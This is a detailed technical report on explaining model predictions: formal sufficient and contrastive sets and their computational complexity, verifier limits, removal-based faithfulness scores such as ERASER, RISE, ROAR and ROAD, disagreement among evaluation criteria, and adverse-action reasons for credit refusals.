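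The set depends on the order in which the inputs are tested and may not be the smallest possible. Suppose a filter flags any email that contains "prize", or both "free" and "cash", and an email contains all three words. A tester who starts with "prize" can drop it from the set, because the other two words guarantee that the email is flagged. Neither of those can then be dropped, so the result is {free, cash}. A tester who starts with "free" can drop it and then "cash", leaving {prize}.

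For neural networks, researchers often let the free inputs vary only slightly from their original values. The proof then covers small changes but not larger ones, such as blacking out the rest of an image. If the prediction stays the same under every small change to all inputs at once, the empty set is a valid explanation. This is reassuring about the model's stability but doesn't tell the user which inputs mattered.

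### Guarantees with a chosen probability

An absolute guarantee can require a very large set, because a single odd combination of values is enough to break it. The usual way to relax it is to choose a probability δ and a distribution from which to draw the other units. A set S is then sufficient if

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ,

and it is contrastive if

Pr(f(z) ≠ f(x) | z_{D∖S} = x_{D∖S}) ≥ δ.

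Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced an early practical version, Anchors, in 2018. It looks for a short rule, such as "the email contains 'free'", for which the prediction stays the same on at least a chosen share of the inputs that match it. It estimates this share by sampling, so a rule can pass by chance even when its true share is too low, as some did in the loan test by Watson and colleagues.

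Xing and Lagniez apply the same idea to classifiers of three-dimensional shapes. Their program divides a shape into regions, keeps some of them and replaces the others with patches from a stored collection. It samples replacements until a statistical bound shows that the success rate, the share of replacements that leave the prediction unchanged, is above or below the threshold. If it reaches its sample limit first, it uses the observed rate, which is weaker evidence. If 100 random replacements all leave the prediction unchanged, the success rate is at least about 97%, with 95% confidence.

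Relaxing the guarantee also breaks monotonicity, meaning that adding an input to a set that is enough can make it no longer enough. Suppose the either-word filter flags an email that contains "free" but not "prize", and each word independently appears in half of all emails. With nothing fixed, the probability of a spam verdict is 3/4. Fixing the absence of "prize" lowers it to 1/2, because only "free" can now trigger the filter. With δ = 0.7, the empty set is therefore enough, but the set containing only the "prize" input is not.

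Without monotonicity, remove-and-verify can return a set that isn't subset-minimal, as backward selection can. Xing and Lagniez assume monotonicity to prove that their sets are minimal, and acknowledge that otherwise they know only that no single region can be removed.

### What is hard to compute

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how hard these questions are to answer for models with yes/no inputs. In the table, "fast" means that the time needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

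| Task | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a given set is enough | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest change that alters the prediction | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Find the smallest set that is enough | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the completions that give a positive prediction | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

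For an NP-complete problem, a program can check a proposed solution quickly, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. For a coNP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". A single counterexample proves that a set of inputs isn't enough, but there is no known short proof that a set is enough. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is harder, because the program must search through sets and check each one against all completions. #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are widely believed to be even harder.

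In a decision tree, a program can check whether a set of inputs is enough by following every branch that agrees with the fixed values and seeing whether they all end in the same class. Remove-and-verify is therefore fast on trees, though it may miss the smallest set. In a linear model, the program can rank the inputs by how far each could lower the score, then free them in order, starting with the ones that could lower it least.

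These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to analyze. They are still a reason to doubt any claim to have found the smallest sufficient set of inputs for a large network's prediction.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that when decision trees or linear models vote on a prediction, the first three tasks are as hard as they are for neural networks. Two linear models are enough to make the tasks intractable, but the tasks remain manageable with only a few trees. With many trees or linear models, the tasks remain hard even if each model is tiny.

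#### Causal explanations

How hard it is to identify an actual cause depends on the definition of causality. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, recount that under Halpern and Pearl's first definition the problem is NP-complete when every variable has two values and Σ₂ᵖ-complete otherwise. They prove that under the updated definition it belongs to a new class, D₂ᵖ. Chockler and colleagues report that under Halpern's later modification it is DP-complete, which means that it combines an NP problem, finding a change that prevents the outcome, with a coNP problem, showing that no smaller change would.

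The problem becomes coNP-complete in the two-level model of pixels and a class, as does checking whether a set is a minimal sufficient set for one masking value. One run of the classifier shows whether the set is sufficient, but confirming that no smaller part of it is sufficient may take exponentially many runs. Chockler and colleagues, who count each run as a single step, conclude that an efficient exact method is very unlikely.

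*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* proves that a causal explanation that must hold for all possible values is the same as an abductive explanation. It also classifies checking abductive explanations as coNP-complete, which is hard to reconcile with Izza and Marques-Silva's earlier result that the problem is DP-complete for random forests. Confirming that an abductive explanation is minimal requires finding, for each unit in it, an input that changes the prediction once that unit is free to vary. That search is an NP problem, in addition to the coNP problem of checking that the units are enough to keep the prediction.

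### Why averages are easier than single predictions

Probabilistic explanations are hard even for simple models. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, cite a proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding even a subset-minimal sufficient set is NP-hard for a decision tree. Their own result is that the problem becomes much easier when the explanation covers a whole dataset. They average the probability over all inputs x and require

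E_x[Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S)] ≥ δ.

This average never falls when the tester fixes another unit. In the either-word filter, with each word in half of all emails, the probability that two random emails get the same verdict is (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625. If they must also agree on "prize", the probability is 1 for emails that contain the word and 1/2 for those that don't, an average of 0.75. If they must agree on both words, it is 1. Fixing the absence of "prize" lowered the probability for the single email without it, but the gain from emails that contain the word outweighs that loss in the average.

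Because the average is monotonic, greedy removal always ends at a subset-minimal set. If the distribution is a finite dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. But Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that, even with a finite dataset, no polynomial-time method can find such a set for single predictions by neural networks or tree ensembles unless P = NP.

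The gap is wider when looking for the smallest sets. If the features are independent, a greedy search can find a contrastive set for the whole dataset that is close to the smallest possible size. The ratio between the two sizes grows at most with the logarithm of the number of records. For a single prediction, no efficient method can guarantee any bound on this ratio unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one record.

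The efficient version identifies the columns that determine the model's decisions on average, so it doesn't explain any single decision. The guarantee also covers only the records in the dataset. If every record has a different income, fixing income leaves only the original record to compare with, so income alone passes with a probability of 1 even if the model ignores it. Grouping such values into ranges before testing helps avoid this.

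### Neural additive models

For a single prediction, designing the model differently can make a proof much cheaper. A neural additive model computes

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + β,

where each fᵢ is a small neural network that reads one input and β is a constant. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this structure to find the smallest sufficient set. Their program first has a verifier work out how far each input could push the score towards the opposite decision, which it can do for all inputs in parallel. It then sorts the inputs by this amount and finds how many of the least harmful ones it can free.

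Suppose the score is 1.0 above the threshold and four inputs could lower it by up to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Freeing the first three lowers it by at most 0.9, so fixing the fourth is enough. If the program instead freed the fourth input first, it couldn't free any of the others and would have to report three inputs.

After the preparation, the number of checks the new method needs on the full model grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The table compares it with remove-and-verify. Both methods use α,β-CROWN, and the sizes are average numbers of inputs.

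| Method | Breast Cancer | Credit | HELOC (home loans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 4.00 in 36 s | 3.76 in 133 s | 5.59 in 318 s |
| Remove-and-verify, column order | 16.58 in 635 s | 12.42 in 474 s | 15.60 in 146 s |
| Remove-and-verify, sensitivity order | 16.27 in 637 s | 3.82 in 408 s | 9.45 in 250 s |

The order of removal mattered a lot on the credit data, where sorting inputs by sensitivity brought the sets from remove-and-verify close to the smallest size. On the home loan data, the new method was slower than either version of remove-and-verify, but its sets were much smaller.

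Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also replaced each proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only 5 to 7 seconds and gave smaller sets, but a verifier confirmed 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the home loan data. The samples had missed narrow ranges of values that changed the prediction. This is the most direct evidence here that passing many removal tests doesn't guarantee that a set is enough.

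#### Adding interactions

In an additive model, the effect of one input can't depend on another. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that if components can take a small fixed number of inputs together, finding the smallest sufficient set becomes as hard as in a general network. They also offer two ways to avoid this difficulty.

The first approach is to require that the prediction hold even if components assume different values for the same free input. Suppose two components share an input that can be 0 or 1. At 0, they contribute −2 and 3. At 1, they contribute 3 and −2, so the total is always 1. If each component can assume its own worst case, the total falls to −4 and this stronger guarantee fails. A set that passes is sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary.

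The second is to build models whose interactions fall into small separate groups, so that the program can treat each group as one component. This gave smaller sets on average than remove-and-verify on all nine datasets, and it was the fastest method on seven. On the home loan data, the sets contained 21% of the inputs and took 710 seconds to find, compared with 55% and 2,991 seconds for remove-and-verify in column order. Some average times for remove-and-verify are very close to 3,600 seconds, which suggests that a one-hour limit stopped it early and left its sets larger than necessary.

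### How large a model verifiers can handle

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues concede that verifiers "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual contest that provides the best evidence on current limits. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by a verifier that its developers built in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

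The largest network in the contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though the tools could not necessarily answer every question about it. The two networks in the dedicated vision transformer benchmark had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The organisers had reduced the number of layers because transformers are difficult to verify. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) ran α,β-CROWN on convolutional image classifiers with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

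Memory is one of the limits. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any of its own calculations. In their tests on wide networks, splitting the weights between two graphics processors reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% without changing the computed bounds.

The difficulty of verifying a prediction depends on which input changes the proof must cover, as well as on the size of the network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a method that verifies the next-token prediction of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, in about 18 seconds per example, but only within a bounded neighbourhood of each input. At that speed, remove-and-verify would take about half an hour to run the 100 checks needed to find an abductive explanation for a 100-token prompt.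 Each check would also have to allow any of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens in every freed position, which is far harder to prove than the bounded case.

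## Scoring explanations by removal

Many explanations are made without removing inputs. Some methods rank words by their gradients, and in some datasets people have marked the words that seem to support the label. Researchers can test any of these explanations by removing the units it names, or by keeping only those units, and seeing how the model's output changes.

Explanations can also be scored by how well they match human judgement, but this can penalise an accurate explanation, because models don't always work the way people do. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed this with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, in which each pixel's contribution is its weight times its value. They checked whether the pixel with the largest contribution lay inside a box around the digit, and it did for 100% of the images. Then they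 changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it contributed most to every class. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, because the change added the same amount to every class, but the share of images where the top pixel lay inside the box fell to 0%, even though the explanation still described the model's calculation exactly.

Whether a removal test finds this pixel important depends on which output the test measures. Removing the pixel lowers every raw class score by the same amount, but the usual conversion to probabilities depends only on the differences between those scores, so the probabilities would stay the same.

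### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced the two scores that researchers now use most often for text. If an explanation names the set S, then

comprehensiveness = v(D) − v(D∖S) and sufficiency = v(D) − v(S).

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the tester removes the named units, so higher is better. For a single unit, it equals the leave-one-out importance. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when the tester keeps only the named units, so lower is better, although the name suggests the opposite.

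In both spam filters, removing every word lowers the spam probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so the maximum of either score is 0.8.

| Filter | Explanation | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-word | {free} | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Either-word | {free, prize} | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Both-words | {free} | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
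| Both-words | {free, prize} | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

The explanation {free} gets the best possible score on sufficiency and the worst on comprehensiveness for the either-word filter, and the reverse for the both-words filter. Naming both words gives perfect scores on both measures for both filters, but so does naming the whole email, so the scores mean little unless the tester limits the size of the explanation. If the limit is one word, no explanation of the either-word filter can have a comprehensiveness above 0, so a low score can result from how the model works rather than from a fault in the explanation.

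Many methods rank all the words instead of naming a set. DeYoung and colleagues score a ranking by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens and averaging the results. On seven datasets, they compared a random ranking with rankings from LIME, gradients and attention (the weights the network gives to tokens when it combines information from them). The table shows three of the datasets, with comprehensiveness before the slash and sufficiency after it.

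| Ranking | Film reviews | Fact-checking | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME did best on all three, which is not very surprising, since it also works by removing words. On fact-checking, attention was hardly better than chance. But on film reviews, attention matched the words people marked more closely than LIME did, which is another reason not to substitute agreement with human markings for a removal test.

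The random row is needed to interpret the others because the score of a random ranking differs between datasets. LIME's sufficiency of 0.389 on sentence pairs is a good result because a random ranking got 0.487 there, although it is worse than the 0.330 that a random ranking got on film reviews. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that these are the best possible scores, and they describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

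#### What a negative or low score can mean

Both scores can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the named words, which counts against the explanation. A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with only those words than with the full text.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) describe a film review in which people had marked the words "the greatest family-oriented". The model was more confident in a positive rating when given only these words than when given the whole review, so the rest of the review must have lowered its confidence. They therefore suggest reading sufficiency as a measure of the context's effect. They scored human-marked words with four language models on several tasks. For the same marked words, average sufficiency was generally positive for BERT and negative for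 ModernBERT, a newer variant. Good sufficiency also did not predict whether training a model to attend to those words would improve its accuracy.

The same problem affects comparisons between versions of a model. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to make them more efficient, then scored LIME and SHAP explanations of the smaller models. Both scores often got worse, sometimes while accuracy hardly changed.

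Tropeano and colleagues conclude that removing layers from a model makes its explanations less faithful, but lower confidence could also reduce their scores. Comprehensiveness, the fall in an answer's probability after removing the inputs an explanation marks as important, can't exceed the probability the model started with. If a smaller model gives its answers a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the highest possible score is a third lower, even if its explanations are just as accurate. Dividing each score by the fall from removing all the inputs would help to separate the effect of lower confidence from that of less faithful explanations.

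### Deletion and insertion curves

For images, *RISE* (2018) introduced two scores that use the whole ranking. The deletion curve shows the class probability as the tester removes pixels, starting with the most important. A good ranking makes the probability drop sharply, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve shows the probability as the tester adds pixels in the same order to an image that starts without them, so a larger area is better.

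Other papers describe the tests by the order of removal. Removing the most important units first gives the deletion curve. Removing the least important units first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, if both use the same replacement values.

Suppose an email contains "free", "prize" and two irrelevant words, "hello" and "there". One ranking puts the two informative words at the top, and the other puts "prize" last. Joining the points with straight lines and scaling the length of the curve to 1 gives these areas:

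| Filter | Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-word | free, prize, hello, there | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Either-word | free, hello, there, prize | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both-words | free, prize, hello, there | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Both-words | free, hello, there, prize | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Insertion can't detect the misplaced word in the either-word filter because adding "free" alone restores the whole score. Deletion misses it in the both-words filter, where removing "free" alone eliminates the whole score. A tester who reports only one curve will therefore miss one of these mistakes.

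A more serious problem is that a ranking can do well on deletion without containing any information about the network. Wang and Wang deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs and found that a random order reduced the accuracy of the VGG-16 network faster than Grad-CAM's order did. Grad-CAM marks compact areas, so deleting its top pixels leaves the rest of the picture intact, whereas random deletion puts holes everywhere. Accuracy probably fell faster because these scattered holes made the pictures less like the network's training images. This out-of-distribution problem also affects the choice of replacement value.

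### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this problem by training a new model on the altered images. Their test, Remove And Retrain or ROAR, has five steps:

1. Train a model and use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every image with the average colour.
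3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
5. Compare the results with those for a random ranking. The method whose removals lower accuracy most is the best.

The retrained model was trained on images with average-coloured pixels, so the altered test images resemble its training data. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original ResNet-50 classified only 0.5% of the images correctly. A retrained one classified 63.53% correctly, compared with 76.68% on complete images. Most of the original model's drop in accuracy therefore came from the altered images being unlike its training data, not from a lack of information about the class.

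Three popular gradient methods (plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) generally did no better than random rankings on the test, and often did worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both make 15 noisy copies of an image and compute an explanation for each. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of the explanation values, while VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared values. Basic SmoothGrad, which averages the values without squaring them, did no better than random.

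Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the most important pixels and removing the rest before retraining. All the methods then got similar results, so this version is of little use for telling them apart.

#### Why ROAR judges the data as well as the model

A retrained model may rely on a substitute for whatever the tester removed. Suppose a filter uses only the word "free", but every spam email in the training data contains both "free" and "prize". The correct explanation of each spam verdict is {free}. If the tester removes "free" from all the emails and retrains, the new filter will learn to use "prize" instead and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the correct explanation the worst possible score.

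*GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues accept that the retrained model is not the one they set out to explain, and that redundant inputs can make a good explanation look bad. They argue that the test is still useful when accuracy falls, because the removed inputs were then very likely informative to the original model too.

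Hooker and colleagues tested removal with and without retraining on generated data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. They fitted a linear model, then removed inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the informative inputs had been ranked first, but with retraining it didn't fall until the 12 were gone. They take this as proof that retraining is needed.

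However, the formula behind the data suggests that the original model did depend on the 12 uninformative inputs. All 16 inputs contained varying amounts of the same random noise, which was typically about ten times as large as the signal. A linear model can predict more accurately by using the 12 uninformative inputs to estimate this noise and subtract it from the other four. The test without retraining would therefore have detected a real dependence. A retrained model can do the subtraction with the four informative inputs alone, so it doesn't need the others. ROAR correctly showed that the data contained enough information without the 12 inputs, but not that the original model ignored them.

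### Information in the shape of the gaps

A retrained model can also learn from where the missing pixels are. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions this as a weakness of ROAR, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured its size in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a model must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the tester removes it, which leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained model can read the answer from the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good explanation scores badly.

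Rong and colleagues tested how much the holes reveal about an image's class by training a network on the masks alone. With masks from one explanation method, the network identified the correct class out of ten in CIFAR-10 almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

They address this by filling the gaps in a way that is hard to see. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four that share an edge with it and 1/12 for the four at its corners. When neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the averages.

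This made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated.

| Comparison | Average colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
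| Most important first against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Retraining against no retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Retraining against no retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

One version of integrated gradients scored worst of four related methods in one removal order and best in the other when removed pixels were replaced with the average colour. It scored best in both orders when they were replaced with averages of neighbouring pixels.

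Retraining hardly changed the ranking of explanation methods once the removed inputs were filled in well, so Rong and colleagues propose skipping it. Their test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, while ROAR took 3,903 seconds. ROAD also tests the original model instead of a retrained one.

Rong and colleagues don't aim for a correlation of 1, since a method might be good at finding irrelevant pixels and bad at finding important ones. The spam filters show that the two orders can legitimately give different results. Filling gaps from their surroundings also has a drawback, because an average of the neighbours can restore much of what a single missing pixel contained, but far more is lost when the hole is large.

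### Smooth maps get better results

The shape of the removed area can affect scores on these benchmarks even when the explanation has nothing to do with the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran ROAR on bird photographs with two kinds of random removal. One removed scattered pixels, and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area.

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
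|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

ROAR rates a random rectangle as a far better explanation than random pixels, although neither contains any information about the model. A retrained network can reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not a bird's head. Without retraining, scattered holes seem to do more damage, as they did in Wang and Wang's comparison with Grad-CAM. Retraining may therefore have replaced a bias towards scattered maps with a bias towards compact ones.

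Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from real explanation methods, using two simple filters that had no access to the model or the images. They tested each filter in 81 comparisons, one for each combination of three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 74 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. For ROAD, the figures were 76 and 78, so filling the gaps better doesn't remove the effect. A map's smoothness alone predicted its ROAR result with an R² between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit.

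The theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory. If a program transforms a map using no other input, the new map can't contain more information about the model than the old one. A better ROAR result therefore doesn't prove that a map is more informative.

Song and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which the label always equals the first of two inputs and the second is a coin toss. Half of the models treat the first input as important and the other half treat the second as important, and each model's explanation names the input it uses. If a program changes every explanation to name the first input, the explanations no longer contain any information about the models. But the explanations' ROAR result improves, because removing the first input makes the label unpredictable.

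The blurring experiment is weaker evidence than this example, because gradient maps are noisy and blurring may have made some of them better rankings. Averaging can reduce noise without adding information. For example, the average of ten noisy measurements of a person's height is usually closer to the truth than any one measurement. The rectangles and the constructed example are stronger evidence, because those explanations had no connection to the model. Song and colleagues still think ROAR is worth using and recommend reporting each map's smoothness next to its result.

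### Optimising the score directly

If high comprehensiveness makes an explanation good, a program can search for the set of words that maximises it. Hase and colleagues tested this with two transformer models on six text datasets. They searched for the best sets of tokens to keep, to optimise sufficiency, and the best sets to remove, to optimise comprehensiveness. Each set contained 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

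They compared four search methods of their own with established methods, including LIME, Anchors and integrated gradients, and gave every method the same amount of computation. The simplest method in the comparison was random search, which tries random sets and keeps the best one. This is a much tougher standard than that of DeYoung and colleagues, who averaged the results of ten random rankings.

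Only the researchers' own method, parallel local search, consistently beat random search, which guesses repeatedly and keeps the best guess. A local search starts with one set of inputs and makes small changes that improve the score, and the parallel version runs several searches at once. It beat the second-best method by as much as 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 points on comprehensiveness. A tester who has enough computing power to run LIME and only wants a good value on one of these scores may do as well with random search.

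The comparison is circular if we treat it as evidence that the search gives better explanations. Parallel local search is designed to optimise the score used to compare the methods, while integrated gradients is designed for a different purpose and doesn't use that score. The result shows that the search is good at finding high-scoring sets. Whether those sets are good explanations depends on whether the score measures what the reader wants to know, which the experiment doesn't test.

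Optimising the score is fine when the score defines the goal. An engineer who needs ten words whose removal will lower a spam probability as far as possible should search for them directly. It is risky when the score is only a sign of something else, because words can score well without that other quality. For example, the single word "did", left over from the question about Tesla, had an excellent sufficiency score.

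Wang and Wang complain that many researchers introduce a metric as a by-product of their own explanation method, to demonstrate the method's advantages. *RISE*, for example, introduced the deletion and insertion scores along with its method. A fairer test would score each explanation with a replacement value or a criterion that no competing method optimised. Fong and Vedaldi similarly checked their blur masks with other replacements.

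### Why criteria disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight criteria in a common form to find out where they differ. Each criterion specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons into one number. ROAR doesn't fit this form, because it changes the model as well as the input.

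| Criterion | What the tester alters | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation infidelity | any units, according to a chosen rule | the stated importances predict the change in the score |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of a fixed size | sets with a higher total importance cause larger falls |
| Comprehensiveness | the named units | the score falls |
| Area over the perturbation curve | the top-ranked units, in growing sets | the score falls early |
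| Prediction gap on important features | the top-ranked units | the score moves, up or down |
| Sufficiency | everything except the named units | the score stays high |
| Insertion area | everything except the top-ranked units, in growing sets | the score recovers early |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | everything except the top-ranked units | the score doesn't move |

Small differences between the criteria in this table can change whether an explanation scores well or badly. In Fong and Vedaldi's example, covering the truck's bumper raised the probability of "truck" by 0.133. An explanation that named the bumper would lose 0.133 points on comprehensiveness but gain 0.133 on a criterion that counts changes in either direction.

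#### Three criteria and three different winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four inputs that scores 20 when all are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 for inputs 1 to 4, respectively. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between these drops and the importances an explanation assigns to the inputs. The other two criteria use the two inputs that the explanation ranks highest.

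| Stated importance of inputs 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one criterion. The first gives every leave-one-out importance exactly, but the model scores only 1 out of 20 when just its top two inputs, 1 and 2, are kept. Restoring an input never lowers this model's score, so the criteria can disagree even without the kind of reversal that occurs in "good, not bad".

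The either-word filter is an even simpler example of how infidelity can mislead. If the tester removes one word at a time, an explanation that gives "free" and "prize" an importance of 0 each has a perfect infidelity score of 0. It correctly lists the leave-one-out importances, but a reader would take it to mean that neither word mattered.

#### What the explanation asserts

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that these criteria measure different quantities. A faithful explanation must make an accurate claim about the model, but a list of highlighted words doesn't specify the claim. It could mean that the prediction depended on those words or that those words alone were enough to produce it. A tester has to decide which claim the explanation makes before choosing a criterion, which depends on how people will use the explanation.

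This is convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which correspond to the two questions at the start of this report, but it doesn't account for all the disagreement in practice. When Rong and colleagues changed only how the removed pixels were filled in, the correlation between removal orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61, so much of the earlier conflict came from the way the tests removed pixels. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement value is part of the claim or part of the measurement.

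Their framework also considers only a model's inputs and outputs. They acknowledge that a faithful explanation could instead be defined as one where the model's internal calculation runs through the units named in the explanation, which no criterion in the table could test.

### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to a case where the law requires an explanation. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the "principal reasons". Regulation B implements the act, and its official interpretation, as Shanklin and colleagues quote it, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

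The official interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but it gives two examples. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

If a credit scoring system made the decision, the reasons given for it must relate only to factors the system scored. This seems to rule out any method that can give importance to a column the model doesn't use, as conditional sampling does when columns are correlated.

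Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose which reasons to give for a complex model's decisions, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related columns into factors, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant's score with that of a reference profile the model would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors. The notice to the applicant names the factors with the largest shares.

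#### Choosing the reference profile

In this test, the reference profile supplies the replacement values. Shanklin and colleagues argue that it should be close to the standard for approval. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and one of its purposes is to show applicants where they fell short. The regulator's example of people at or just above the passing score also supports this. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a more favourable profile, with every value at the 75th percentile.

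In our earlier example, the lender refused a 40-year-old with four missed payments, and replacing the payment record with the average for all applicants changed nothing. Suppose we instead use the averages for applicants who only just passed, which are an age of 42 and three missed payments. Replacing the payment record then raises the score from 0.4 to 0.5, enough for approval, while replacing the age raises it only to 0.42, so the payment record is clearly the main reason for the refusal.

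#### Factors that count only together

The law gives less guidance on factors that interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. The model's score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse. A short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the record.

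The Shapley values divide the 4 equally between the history and the credit use, so each gets 2. A notice with two reasons therefore lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors in the notice. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

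Ranking factors by what removing each one alone would change doesn't always work either. If two problems are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, removing just one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears important, as in the either-word filter.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't determine which notice to choose. The table applies the logic of each measure to the possible notices, using the four problems' combined effect of 9.5.

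| Reasons in the notice | Fall in the score if the applicant corrects both | Effect that remains if these are the only problems |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, high credit use | 4 | 4 |
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, high credit use | 7 | 3 |

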